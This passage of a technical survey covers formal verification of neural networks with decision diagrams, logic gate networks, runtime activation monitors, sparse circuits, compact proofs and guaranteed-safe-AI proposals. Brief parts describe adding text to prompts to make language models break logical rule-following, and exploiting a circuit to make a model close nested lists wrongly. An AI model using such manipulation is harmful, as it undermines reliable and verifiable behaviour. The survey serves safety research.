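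Nolte and colleagues therefore reduce the number of inputs with principal component analysis, which finds the few directions that account for most of the variation in the data. Sixteen numbers are enough to reconstruct recognisable 784-pixel digits. Searching only these directions can find adversarial images for the original network but cannot prove that there are none. If the reduction becomes the network's first step, the network ignores all other variation, so a proof in the smaller space holds for all 784 pixels. They accept this change as long as the network remains accurate. They write that even with this method, TADS do not yet scale as well as the leading verifiers.

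Another option is to leave some paths unfinished. In Schlüter and Nolte's partial TADS, an unfinished end point stores the linear function computed so far and the number of the next step in the network, so a program can continue from there later if the path matters. This saves memory when a question concerns only a few paths, but a complete proof must still cover the others. Verifiers can often cover them with bound propagation, which may settle a whole group of paths without listing them. Schlüter and Nolte expect that scaling will "probably always be a problem" for full TADS.

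### Controllers with a few inputs

Networks that control simple machines are better suited to this approach because they often have only a few inputs. Chang and colleagues convert such networks into equivalent decision trees, using linear programming to create only the branches that some input can reach. Once every neuron's state is known, the tree compares the outputs to find the chosen action.

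The experiments converted networks for two standard control problems into trees. In MountainCar, the network receives a car's position and speed and chooses to accelerate left, accelerate right or do nothing. In CartPole, it receives four numbers and balances a pole on a cart. The largest MountainCar network had two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and every conversion took less than a minute. The trees grew faster for CartPole, as the region formula predicts for four inputs instead of two.

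The aim was to prove, for example, that the car reaches the top of a hill within a certain number of steps from any starting point in an interval. The formula for such a proof needs a copy of the controller for every step. A tree simplifies each copy because it relates the inputs directly to the action, without variables for the neurons in between. For a network with one hidden neuron, whose tree has three leaves, the solver took more than 60,000 seconds above 38 steps with the original network, and above 64 steps with the tree.

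For larger controllers, Chang and colleagues calculated a box around the reachable states every step or two, instead of putting all the steps into one formula. Verifying the trees was up to 21 times faster than verifying the networks for MountainCar, and up to twice as fast for CartPole. They used their own solver for both and left comparisons with the leading verification tools to future work. Running the tree takes longer than running the network, so they suggest using the network to control the machine and the tree only for proofs.

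Chang and colleagues describe the size of their trees as polynomial in the network's width, which holds only for a fixed number of inputs, layers and actions. The exponent is roughly the number of inputs times the number of layers. Verifiers that store no diagram already handle the competition's larger aircraft networks, which also have few inputs.

### Diagrams for probabilistic programs

The idea behind XADDs has worked on a larger scale outside neural networks. *Scalable Probabilistic Program Verification via Typed Extended Decision Diagrams* (Basgöze, Batz and colleagues, June 2026) introduced diagrams whose nodes can test logical formulas about whole numbers, real numbers and arrays. They use these diagrams to verify probabilistic programs, which make some choices at random. Their method scaled the verification of one network protocol from 5 to 25 participants.

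One of their examples is a program that goes through an array of N numbers and flips a coin for each positive one. If the coin lands heads, the program sets x to 0. With m positive numbers, the expected final value of x is its initial value divided by 2^m. Listing every combination of positive and non-positive numbers takes 2^N cases. The diagram only has to track how many positive numbers have occurred so far, so N(N + 1)/2 tests are enough. For N = 20, that is 210 tests instead of about a million cases.

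Removing impossible paths matters here too. For another program with a loop limit of 40, it reduced the diagram from 1,923,612 nodes to 1,723.

In the array example, the diagram stays small because every positive number has the same effect, so their order doesn't matter. The grid diagram of a binarized neuron is small for the same reason. In a ReLU network with trained real weights, each neuron adds a different linear function to the next layer, so the number of active neurons doesn't determine the output.

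## Logic gate networks and diagrams used for one part of a system, 2018 to 2026

Compiling an ordinary neural network into a decision diagram is hard mainly because the diagram has to track many weighted sums at once. Researchers have tried to avoid this in two ways. Some train a network that is a Boolean circuit from the start and has no weighted sums. Others leave the network as it is and use diagrams only in a part of the system that has to store large sets of states.

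### Training a network of gates

A logic gate network consists of layers of two-input gates. There are 16 Boolean functions of two inputs, including AND, OR, XOR and a few that ignore one or both inputs, and training must set each gate to one of them. Gradient descent can't make this choice directly because it works by small adjustments. *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2022) got around this by introducing gates that operate on numbers between 0 and 1 during training. The function a AND b becomes a × b, and a XOR b becomes a + b − 2ab. These formulas give the probability that the gate outputs 1 if its inputs are independently 1 with probabilities a and b.

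Each gate outputs a weighted average of all 16 functions, and training adjusts the weights. Suppose a gate's weights are 0.7 for AND and 0.3 for XOR, and its inputs are 0.8 and 0.5. AND gives 0.4 and XOR gives 0.5, so the output is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.43. After training, the program hardens the network by keeping only the function with the largest weight at each gate, which is AND in this example.

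The connections between gates are usually random and stay fixed. Each class has its own group of output gates, and the network predicts the class whose group has the most 1s. Each numeric input becomes several bits, one per threshold, and a bit is 1 if the input exceeds its threshold. With thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, a brightness of 0.6 becomes 1, 1, 0.

The diagram of a single gate has at most three tests, and a program could combine the gates with Apply, as it would for a hardware circuit. However, the combined diagram may be huge, as it is for multipliers. The final comparison makes it larger because the diagram has to keep a running count for each class.

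### Fairness proofs with a SAT solver

Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, trained logic gate networks on five datasets about people to predict outcomes such as income or credit risk. Each network had three layers of 50 to 300 gates. They checked global fairness, which covers every possible pair of people who differ only in a sensitive attribute, and global robustness, which covers every possible pair who differ only slightly in their numeric features.

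Borderline cases would almost always violate global robustness, so Kresse and colleagues only require the properties to hold when the network is confident. They define confidence as the winning class's share of all the 1s in the output layer. If 90 gates output 1 for the winning class and 30 for the other, the confidence is 90/120 = 0.75. For a threshold κ, the requirement is that

if x and x' are similar and confidence(x) > κ, then class(x) = class(x').

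The formula for the SAT solver contains two copies of the network, one for each person, and the solver looks for a pair that violates the requirement. The program repeats the search with different thresholds to find, to within 0.05, the lowest κ for which no such pair exists.

With a limit of eight hours, the fairness search finished for every model except those for the German Credit dataset with more than 100 gates per layer. Of those, it finished for only one, which had 150 gates. A finished search doesn't mean that a network is always fair, since decisions below the confidence threshold may still depend on the sensitive attribute. Some of the robustness guarantees also cover no inputs. When Kresse and colleagues allowed larger input changes on the two-class income dataset, no input reached the confidence at which the guarantee begins.

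They used no decision diagrams, which the question doesn't require because a single unfair pair is enough to answer it. Enlarging the output layer made the solver much slower, while enlarging the earlier layers made little difference. To compare the classes, the formula has to sort the output bits, which amounts to counting them, and this would be difficult for a diagram too.

The datasets are too small for these results to show much about larger problems. The income dataset has four categorical features and three numeric ones, which have at most 20 levels each and so at most 8,000 combinations. If each categorical feature had ten values, there would be at most 80 million possible inputs, and an ordinary computer could run a 900-gate network on all of them within minutes. German Credit has 16 features, more than any of the others, which may be why its models were the hardest to verify.

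### Accuracy, size and training cost

The first logic gate networks reached 62% accuracy on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, with 5.12 million gates. Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2024), in *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, raised this to 86.29% with 61 million gates. They arranged the gates in small trees and moved each tree across the image like a filter. They also started each gate with about 90% of its weight on the function that copies its first input, so that signals pass through many layers early in training. A binarized network with the same accuracy needs 1.78 billion gates in hardware. According to *ResoLUT* (2026), the 61-million-gate network is still the strongest logic network trained from scratch.

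On handwritten digits, Petersen and colleagues reached 99.35% accuracy with 1.27 million gates. *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* (2026) describes a method that learns the connections as well as the gates, and reports 98.92% with 16,000 gates. The most accurate binarized network in BDD4BNN's original tests reached 88.23%, so logic gate networks lose much less accuracy by taking Boolean form.

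Logic gate networks are hard to improve by adding gates. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks*, found that accuracy levels off as layers become wider because the filters become more alike. Adding a small circuit that chooses a group of filters for each image raised accuracy on the 200-class Tiny-ImageNet from 10.55% to 13.35%. They acknowledge that logic gate networks still lag behind convolutional networks and transformers, and that reaching the size of a large language model remains challenging.

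Extra layers can reduce accuracy. In *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks*, An, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared networks with 12,000 gates per layer on CIFAR-10. With random connections, accuracy fell from 50.6% at 4 layers to 47.9% at 150. When each gate instead combined the output of one gate in the previous layer with one bit of the original image, accuracy rose from 53.6% to 56.5%.

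An and colleagues designed the new wiring to improve training, but it also gives each output gate a small diagram. Evaluating the gate by reading the image bits in layer order requires storing only one bit, the latest gate's output. If no image bit occurs twice, an output gate after 150 layers has an OBDD with at most 301 tests. But the 12,000 output gates read different bits in different orders, and a diagram of the predicted class would have to keep track of all of them at once.

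A common objection to logic gate networks is that training them takes a lot of computation, since every gate has to evaluate 16 functions instead of one. One early network with 5 million gates took 90 hours to train on a graphics processor. Petersen and colleagues later wrote software that is up to 200 times faster per gate. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) replaced each gate's 16 weights with four numbers, one for each row of its truth table, which reduced the number of training steps by a factor of 8.5. Training is therefore less of an obstacle than it was, but faster training alone doesn't solve the problems with width and depth.

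There are few results on language. *Recurrent Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025) reports a translation score of 5.00 on the BLEU scale, which measures overlap with human translations and goes up to 100. A transformer with 16 million parameters scored 5.98 on the same task. Hardening the gates reduced the logic network's score to 4.39. *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate Circuit* (2026) instead converts a pretrained transformer that classifies text into a logic circuit. Its authors know of no earlier conversion of this kind with a reported accuracy.

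### Action policies made of formulas

An action policy chooses an action for each state of an environment. In *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning*, Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues (2026) tested whether policies are easier to verify if they consist mostly of logic. Each neuron in their networks is an AND or an OR of any number of conditions, such as x = 3 or y ≤ 5. A final layer scores each action by adding real weights for the formulas that are true.

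They trained these networks to imitate ordinary neural policies on 26 planning problems, including stacking blocks and driving a truck along an icy road. A policy is safe if it can never reach a failure state before the goal. The table shows the results with a limit of 24 hours per policy and with conditions taken from the planning problem's description.

| Policy | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Out of time | Average share of runs that reach the goal |
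| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original neural networks | 4 | 1 | 21 | 83% |
| Formulas trained to copy the chosen action | 1 | 11 | 14 | 82% |
| Formulas trained to copy the score of every action | 4 | 12 | 10 | 57% |

Verification was often at least ten times faster for the formulas. In one case, the time fell from 22,528 seconds to 43 seconds. But the comparison favours the formulas, because Putrich and colleagues trained several versions for each problem and counted the one with the best verification result. Using formulas also didn't increase the number of policies proved safe. Most of the additional answers were "unsafe", and simulation had already found unsafe runs for 18 of the 21 neural policies that ran out of time.

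Far fewer policies ran out of time when the formulas were smaller. When the networks used a separate condition for each value of each variable, the average formula had 47 conditions for the first kind of training and 65 for the second. With conditions from the problem description, the averages were 6 and 8. Putrich and colleagues also used a general-purpose solver without diagrams.

### Storing activation patterns

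Diagrams are more useful when a program has to store a whole set. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, use them to detect when a network's decision has no precedent in its training data. After training, they run the training images through the network again. For each correctly classified image, they record which neurons in a layer near the output are active, as a pattern of 1s and 0s. One diagram per class stores that class's patterns. When the network is in use, the monitor warns if a new image's pattern is not in the set for the predicted class.

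Requiring an exact match would cause too many warnings, so the method enlarges each set by Hamming distance. Removing one neuron's variable by existential quantification adds every pattern that differs from one in the set only in that neuron. If the set contains only 001, removing the first variable adds 101, the second adds 011, and the third adds 000. The OR of the three results contains all patterns within one flip of 001, and repeating the procedure gives those within two.

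They tested a digit classifier by monitoring a layer of 40 neurons. For a traffic-sign classifier, they monitored only the stop sign, using the quarter of an 84-neuron layer that most influenced the decision. Large layers require such a selection because, in their experience, diagrams become impractical above about 200 variables.

| Flips allowed | Digits: images with a warning | Share of these misclassified | Stop sign: images with a warning | Share of these misclassified |
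| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 15.0% | 19.44% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| 3 | not reported | not reported | 4.58% | 54.54% |

Enlarging the set makes each warning more likely to indicate a real error, but the monitor misses more errors. The digit classifier makes 119 errors per 10,000 images. With no flips allowed, the monitor gives 766 warnings and catches 82 of these errors. With two flips allowed, it gives 60 warnings and catches 19. The stop-sign percentages fit a sample of just 240 images, so the last row probably represents 6 errors among 11 warnings.

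A warning guarantees that no correctly classified training image of the predicted class had a pattern within the chosen distance. Neither a warning nor its absence proves whether the decision is right. This weaker guarantee allows the method to work on networks of any size, because the diagram covers only one layer and patterns close to those seen in training.

A program can also do this without a diagram. The digit dataset has about 6,000 training images per class, so the program can list their patterns and count how many positions in each differ from the new one. A diagram needs at most 40 tests per image, but comparing 6,000 patterns of 40 bits also takes only microseconds. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) reports that a later monitor used binary patterns without diagrams and achieved state-of-the-art detection of unfamiliar inputs.

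*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) describes a version of the monitor that allows for small disturbances, and here diagrams have a clearer advantage. If a disturbance could switch a neuron on or off, the monitor accepts both values. With 20 such neurons, a list of exact patterns needs about a million entries for a single image, while a diagram leaves out the tests for those 20 neurons.

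This version can also use several bits per neuron to record which range its value falls in, but Hamming distance then no longer reflects how far apart the ranges are. If the codes 00, 01, 10 and 11 stand for four ranges in increasing order, the neighbouring ranges 01 and 10 differ in two bits, while 00 and 10, which are further apart, differ in only one.

### Searching the states a policy can reach

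Diagrams can also store a policy directly if the policy is a table. The ACAS Xu networks for aircraft collision avoidance were trained to replace large tables that list the advised turn for each situation. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) shows how to compress these tables into diagrams that return exactly the same advice. A program can then check rules about the advice in the same way as for circuits. Some rules failed, and each counterexample was a real violation in the original table. The proofs cover only the situations listed in the table, not those in between.

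Schubert and Höller (2026), in *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search*, examine where a sequence of decisions leads, which a rule about a single decision doesn't show. They study policies made of several decision trees. Each tree tests conditions such as v1 < 3 and gives every action a score, and the policy chooses the action with the highest total. For example, if three trees give two actions the scores (6, 1), (5, 8) and (1, 5), the totals are 12 and 14, so the policy chooses the second.

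The search works like symbolic model checking, but follows only the steps that the policy would take. In each round, the program divides the current states according to the action the policy chooses, then computes the image of each group under that action. To divide the states, it needs a diagram for each action, containing the states in which the policy chooses it. Schubert and Höller build these diagrams in two ways:

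- The program follows the branches of all the trees together and stops as soon as no other action can catch up. If the leading action is 13 points ahead and the remaining trees can reduce its lead by at most 7 + 5 = 12, the choice is certain.
- The program turns each tree into an ADD with a list of scores at each end point. It adds the ADDs, then replaces each list of totals with the best action.

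The second method often ran out of memory when it covered all states, because adding many trees can produce a huge number of different totals. It worked best when the program reran the method each round for only the current states and let the diagrams return anything for the others. BDD4BNN similarly saves memory by ignoring neuron patterns that do not occur in the region.

Schubert and Höller compared the round-by-round diagrams with predicate abstraction, which groups states by whether they satisfy chosen conditions. Predicate abstraction then searches the groups for a path to an unsafe state and adds conditions if the path is not real. On 30 policies, with limits of 12 hours and 4 gigabytes, the round-by-round diagrams solved 27 and predicate abstraction solved 26. The difference in time was much larger on the harder problems.

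| Problem and number of trees | Round-by-round diagrams | Predicate abstraction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six blocks, 20 trees (first policy) | 138 seconds | 3,153 seconds |
| Six blocks, 10 trees | 12 seconds | 2,118 seconds |
| Eight blocks, 30 trees (first policy) | 1,459 seconds | 12,140 seconds |
| Eight blocks, 5 trees | 10 seconds | not solved |
| Transport, 10 trees | 2 seconds | 1,075 seconds |

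On the ten policies for four blocks, both methods took a few seconds. Both failed on two other policies, but Schubert and Höller solved these in about an hour each with the first way of building the diagrams. For the remaining policy, the round-by-round search ruled out unsafe paths of up to 28 steps.

As in circuit verification, the program uses diagrams to store every state it has found, extend the set up to 166 times and recognise when it stops changing. The decision-tree policies also suit diagrams, because each test compares one variable with a constant. A neural policy depends on weighted sums instead, so even the states found so far could produce too many neuron patterns for a diagram to store.

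## What a large language model would require, as of 2026

No published work appears to have compiled a large language model into a decision diagram, but we can estimate the diagram's size. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, 17 bits are enough to identify each one, so a prompt of 32 tokens takes 544 bits. That is fewer than the 784 pixels of the largest images in BDD4BNN's tests, so the number of inputs isn't the obstacle.

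The model's first step is manageable too. It replaces each token with a fixed list of numbers, for example 4,096 numbers of 8 bits each. Each of these bits depends on only 17 input bits, so by the counting rule its OBDD has at most 16,639 nodes. The difficulties start when the model combines these numbers.

### The size of one neuron

The decision diagram for a neuron with whole-number weights needs at most about n × W nodes, where n is the number of input bits and W is the sum of the absolute weights on those bits. An 8-bit activation counts as eight input bits, whose place values add up to 255. The limits for a neuron that reads 4,096 activations are as follows.

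| Activations | Weights | n | W | n × W |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 bit | −1, 0 or 1 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 1.7 × 10^7 |
| 8 bits | −1, 0 or 1 | 32,768 | 1.0 × 10^6 | 3.4 × 10^10 |
| 8 bits | −127 to 127 | 32,768 | 1.3 × 10^8 | 4.3 × 10^12 |

At 16 bytes per node, these diagrams would take about 270 megabytes, 550 gigabytes and 70 terabytes. These sizes are upper limits that ignore constant factors, and the real diagrams may be smaller. In the first row, the grid formula for a single threshold gives at most 4.2 million nodes. But each limit is for one neuron's diagram, before the program combines it with any others.

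Language models with weights of −1, 0 and 1 already exist. The best known are Microsoft's BitNet b1.58 models, named after the 1.58 bits of information in a three-way choice. *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* (Georganas, Heinecke and Dubey, 2026) measured 29 such ternary models and found that up to 51.5% of a model's weights are zero. A zero weight removes an input from the neuron's diagram. If half the weights are zero, n and W both halve, and the second limit falls to about 9 × 10^9.

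The activations are less favourable. BitNet b1.58 uses 8-bit activations, according to *Bitnet.cpp* (2025), so the second row of the table applies, not the first. According to *TerEffic* (2025), the numbers multiplied together in a ternary model's attention layers also stay in high precision. *TerEffic* says that BitNet b1.58 matches the performance of full-precision models. However, ternary weights can reduce quality. In *TernaryLM* (2026), a small ternary model had a perplexity of 58.4 on unseen text, compared with 28.3 for the same design at full precision. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

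### Combining the neurons

BDD4BNN needs a separate node for each pattern of outputs that a layer produces for inputs in the region. In a language model, a layer's output consists of thousands of numbers for each token, so two prompts will probably almost never produce the same pattern. The diagram would then need about as many nodes as there are prompts and would save no computation compared with running the model on each one.

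Suppose the region contains every prompt that differs from a given 32-token prompt in one token. That is about 4.1 million prompts, few enough to test every one. If two tokens may differ, there are about 8 trillion. There are about 10^163 possible 32-token prompts in total.

A diagram of only the final answer could be much smaller, because many prompts lead to the same answer. To benefit from this, a program would have to build the final diagram without storing the larger ones for the layers in between.

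### Multiplication in attention

Attention multiplies two numbers that both depend on the prompt, whereas an ordinary neuron multiplies its inputs by constants. The model computes a list of numbers called a query for one token and a list called a key for another. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products to get a score. For example, the query (3, 1) and the key (2, 5) give a score of 3 × 2 + 1 × 5 = 11. The model then converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average other numbers computed from the tokens.

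The exponential lower bound for multiplication matters only for long numbers. A product of two 8-bit numbers depends on 16 bits, so each bit of the result has an OBDD with at most 8,447 nodes. Even if a multiplication inside the model needed a large diagram, the final output might not, because later layers may round or discard the product.

To apply the multiplication bound to the final answer, someone would have to find a way to hold part of the prompt constant so that the answer is the middle bit of the product of two long numbers, which the rest of the prompt can set freely. Holding inputs constant never makes an OBDD larger, so the diagram for the whole model would then be at least as large as the one for multiplication.

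A model that can multiply would satisfy this condition. Suppose it correctly answers every question of the form "What is the middle bit of x times y?", where x and y are 128-bit numbers written with one binary digit per token, and the codes for the tokens 0 and 1 differ in a single bit. With the wording fixed, the model computes the middle bit of the product as a function of the bits of x and y, so its OBDD needs more than 3 × 10^17 nodes. This bound holds however the model finds the answer, even if it writes out its working first, as long as its output involves no randomness.

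The argument requires a prompt of more than 256 tokens and a model that always multiplies without mistakes. A model that gets some products wrong computes a different function, which might have a smaller diagram. In a 32-token prompt, the numbers would be too short for the proven bound to matter. So there are good reasons to expect capable models to have huge diagrams, but no proof that any particular model does.

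### Models trained to have small circuits

Worst-case bounds say little about trained networks, which may have structure that a diagram can exploit, as Shi and colleagues' small digit classifier did.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models at OpenAI on Python code so that most weights are zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They chose 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that still performs the task when every other part is frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well.

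One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

The rule this circuit implements has a small OBDD. The diagram reads a 32-token prompt from left to right, checks whether each token is one of two opening marks, and stops when it finds one. Each token takes at most 33 tests, so the whole prompt takes at most 1,056.

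Other circuits are less suited to a diagram. A model determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens. The average represents the nesting depth, so a diagram would have to track a number, not just whether a feature is on or off. A long list also dilutes the average, which causes errors. Gao and colleagues used this to make the model close a nested list incorrectly, and the same method worked on ordinary models.

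A diagram of a circuit may also misrepresent the model the circuit came from, so a correct proof about the circuit could be wrong about the model. A replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but found that the search can produce circuits the model doesn't use. In one test, the search had to find a circuit for a nonsensical task, outputting "is" after male names and "when" after female names. It found one with about 30 nodes and over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she".

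Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied single weights instead of circuits. They removed one weight at a time, had a language model write a short rule for when that weight matters, and tested the rule on new text. The rules were reliable for 15% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' sparse model and for 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary model. Sparse training helps a great deal, but most of the sparse model's nonzero weights still have no reliable short rule.

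Sparse models are also hard to scale. Gao and colleagues (2025) estimate that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and consider the method infeasible for the most capable models. They could not keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the same limit.

Ordinary models may also contain some small circuits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject. However, a single layer of 100 binarized neurons was already difficult for BDD4BNN, and the neurons in this circuit have real-valued outputs. A more complete description of a model may also be large. When Anthropic researchers rewrote a transformer in terms of simpler features, the description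 had more useful weights than the original model had parameters (Transformer Circuits Thread).

### Compact proofs

Understanding how a model works can shorten a proof about it, even without a decision diagram. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one layer and one attention head. It gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copies what it attends to.

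The simplest way to prove the model's accuracy is to run it on all 16.8 million inputs. A shorter proof involves checking the parts that direct attention and the parts that copy numbers separately, using only sequences with at most three different numbers, and assuming the worst case for how the parts combine. Still shorter proofs rely more on the explanation of how the model works to avoid checking every case.

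| Proof | Calculations | Average accuracy proved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run every input | 1.4 × 10^14 | 99.92% |
| Check the parts separately | 3.4 × 10^7 | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2.1 × 10^6 | 70.2% |

The shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because the explanation does not account for everything in the weights. A proof must cover the case where the unexplained remainders in different parts of the model add up in the most harmful way, even if they mostly cancel out in practice.

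These models have small OBDDs. An OBDD for each bit of the true maximum needs at most about 720 tests if it reads the most significant bits first and tracks which of the four numbers can still be the largest. An average model is wrong on about 13,000 inputs, and each error adds at most 24 tests, so roughly 320,000 tests are enough for each output bit. But the errors have to be found first, and running the model on every input to find them takes as much work as the longest proof.

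The errors are harder to control in deeper models. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how to build compact proofs from a crosscoder, a tool that describes several layers with a shared set of features. The error bound for each layer includes the previous layer's error multiplied by the most the layer can magnify a difference. If every layer can double an error, 32 layers can multiply it by more than four billion. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead uses α,β-CROWN to find circuits that provably agree with the model throughout a region. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), both kinds of method still work only on small models.

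Verifiers that do not store a decision diagram have handled an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and they can now handle parts of real language models. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) studies simpler networks trained to imitate a single layer in a more readable form. For sets of inputs based on replacing words with synonyms, Ladner and Althoff proved how far such a network can differ from the layer it imitates. The proofs are mainly for GPT-2, a language model from 2019, but also cover a model with a billion parameters.

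They could not carry such a set through a whole model because attention makes the bounds too loose. They propose verifying each block of layers for a box of possible inputs, then showing that the block's outputs fit inside the next block's input box. So far the outputs do not fit. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the input box they could verify was about five times too small.

### Which properties can be stated exactly

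Even a complete diagram would only help with properties that someone can state exactly, and some of those don't require a diagram. To guarantee that no prompt produces a certain token, a developer can remove that token from the possible outputs. To check whether the name on a job application changes the model's decision, a developer can try 100 names on each of 1,000 applications, which takes 100,000 runs.

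Robustness is harder to define for text than for images. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing one word with a synonym changes GPT-2's next token in 21% of cases. Some of these changes may not be errors, because a word listed as a synonym may have a different meaning in that sentence.

Rule-following can be defined exactly if the rules are logical. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Xue, 2025) considers prompts that contain facts and if-then rules. Suppose the facts are A and D, and the rules are that A implies B, A implies C, D implies E, and C and E together imply F. A correct model derives B, C and E, then F. It must not forget a known fact, skip a rule that applies or add a conclusion that doesn't follow. Xue showed that adding certain text to a prompt can make language models break these conditions. Since each fact is either present or absent, a decision diagram could express the conditions.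 But for ordinary prompts, someone would first have to translate the text into facts and rules.

Whether advice causes harm depends on facts about the world and on what people do with the advice, as Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. "Never gives harmful advice" therefore cannot be defined by a model's inputs and outputs alone. One could instead require that the model never give advice it believes to be harmful, but checking this would need a reliable way to extract the model's beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases.

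Dalrymple and colleagues nevertheless argue that powerful AI systems need mathematical safety guarantees. They propose combining a safety specification with a world model, which describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and a verifier that proves the specification holds in that model. The guarantee depends on the world model's accuracy. In their example, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a property proved in it holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is 0.001, this lower bound falls to about 37% after 1,000 steps.

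Critics object that such world models are far out of reach. Engineers used formal verification on the design of a computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. This could rule out design errors, but it could not prove that the landing would succeed. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, raises a similar objection about biology, estimating that one proposal would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but doing so doesn't make them accurate enough for a strong guarantee.

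The critics' objection is weaker for narrow tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Checking an order against a list of forbidden sequences is a precisely defined task, but deciding whether a new sequence is dangerous requires the biology that the critics consider out of reach.

Another of their examples is a language model that translates a program into another programming language and supplies a proof that both versions behave the same. The verifier checks the translation, so nobody has to understand or verify the model. Decision diagrams could be used in the same way to check hardware. If a language model designs a digital circuit, an engineer can check whether it behaves the same as a trusted design by comparing their OBDDs, provided that both diagrams fit in memory. The proof would cover only that circuit, so each new design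 would have to be checked separately.
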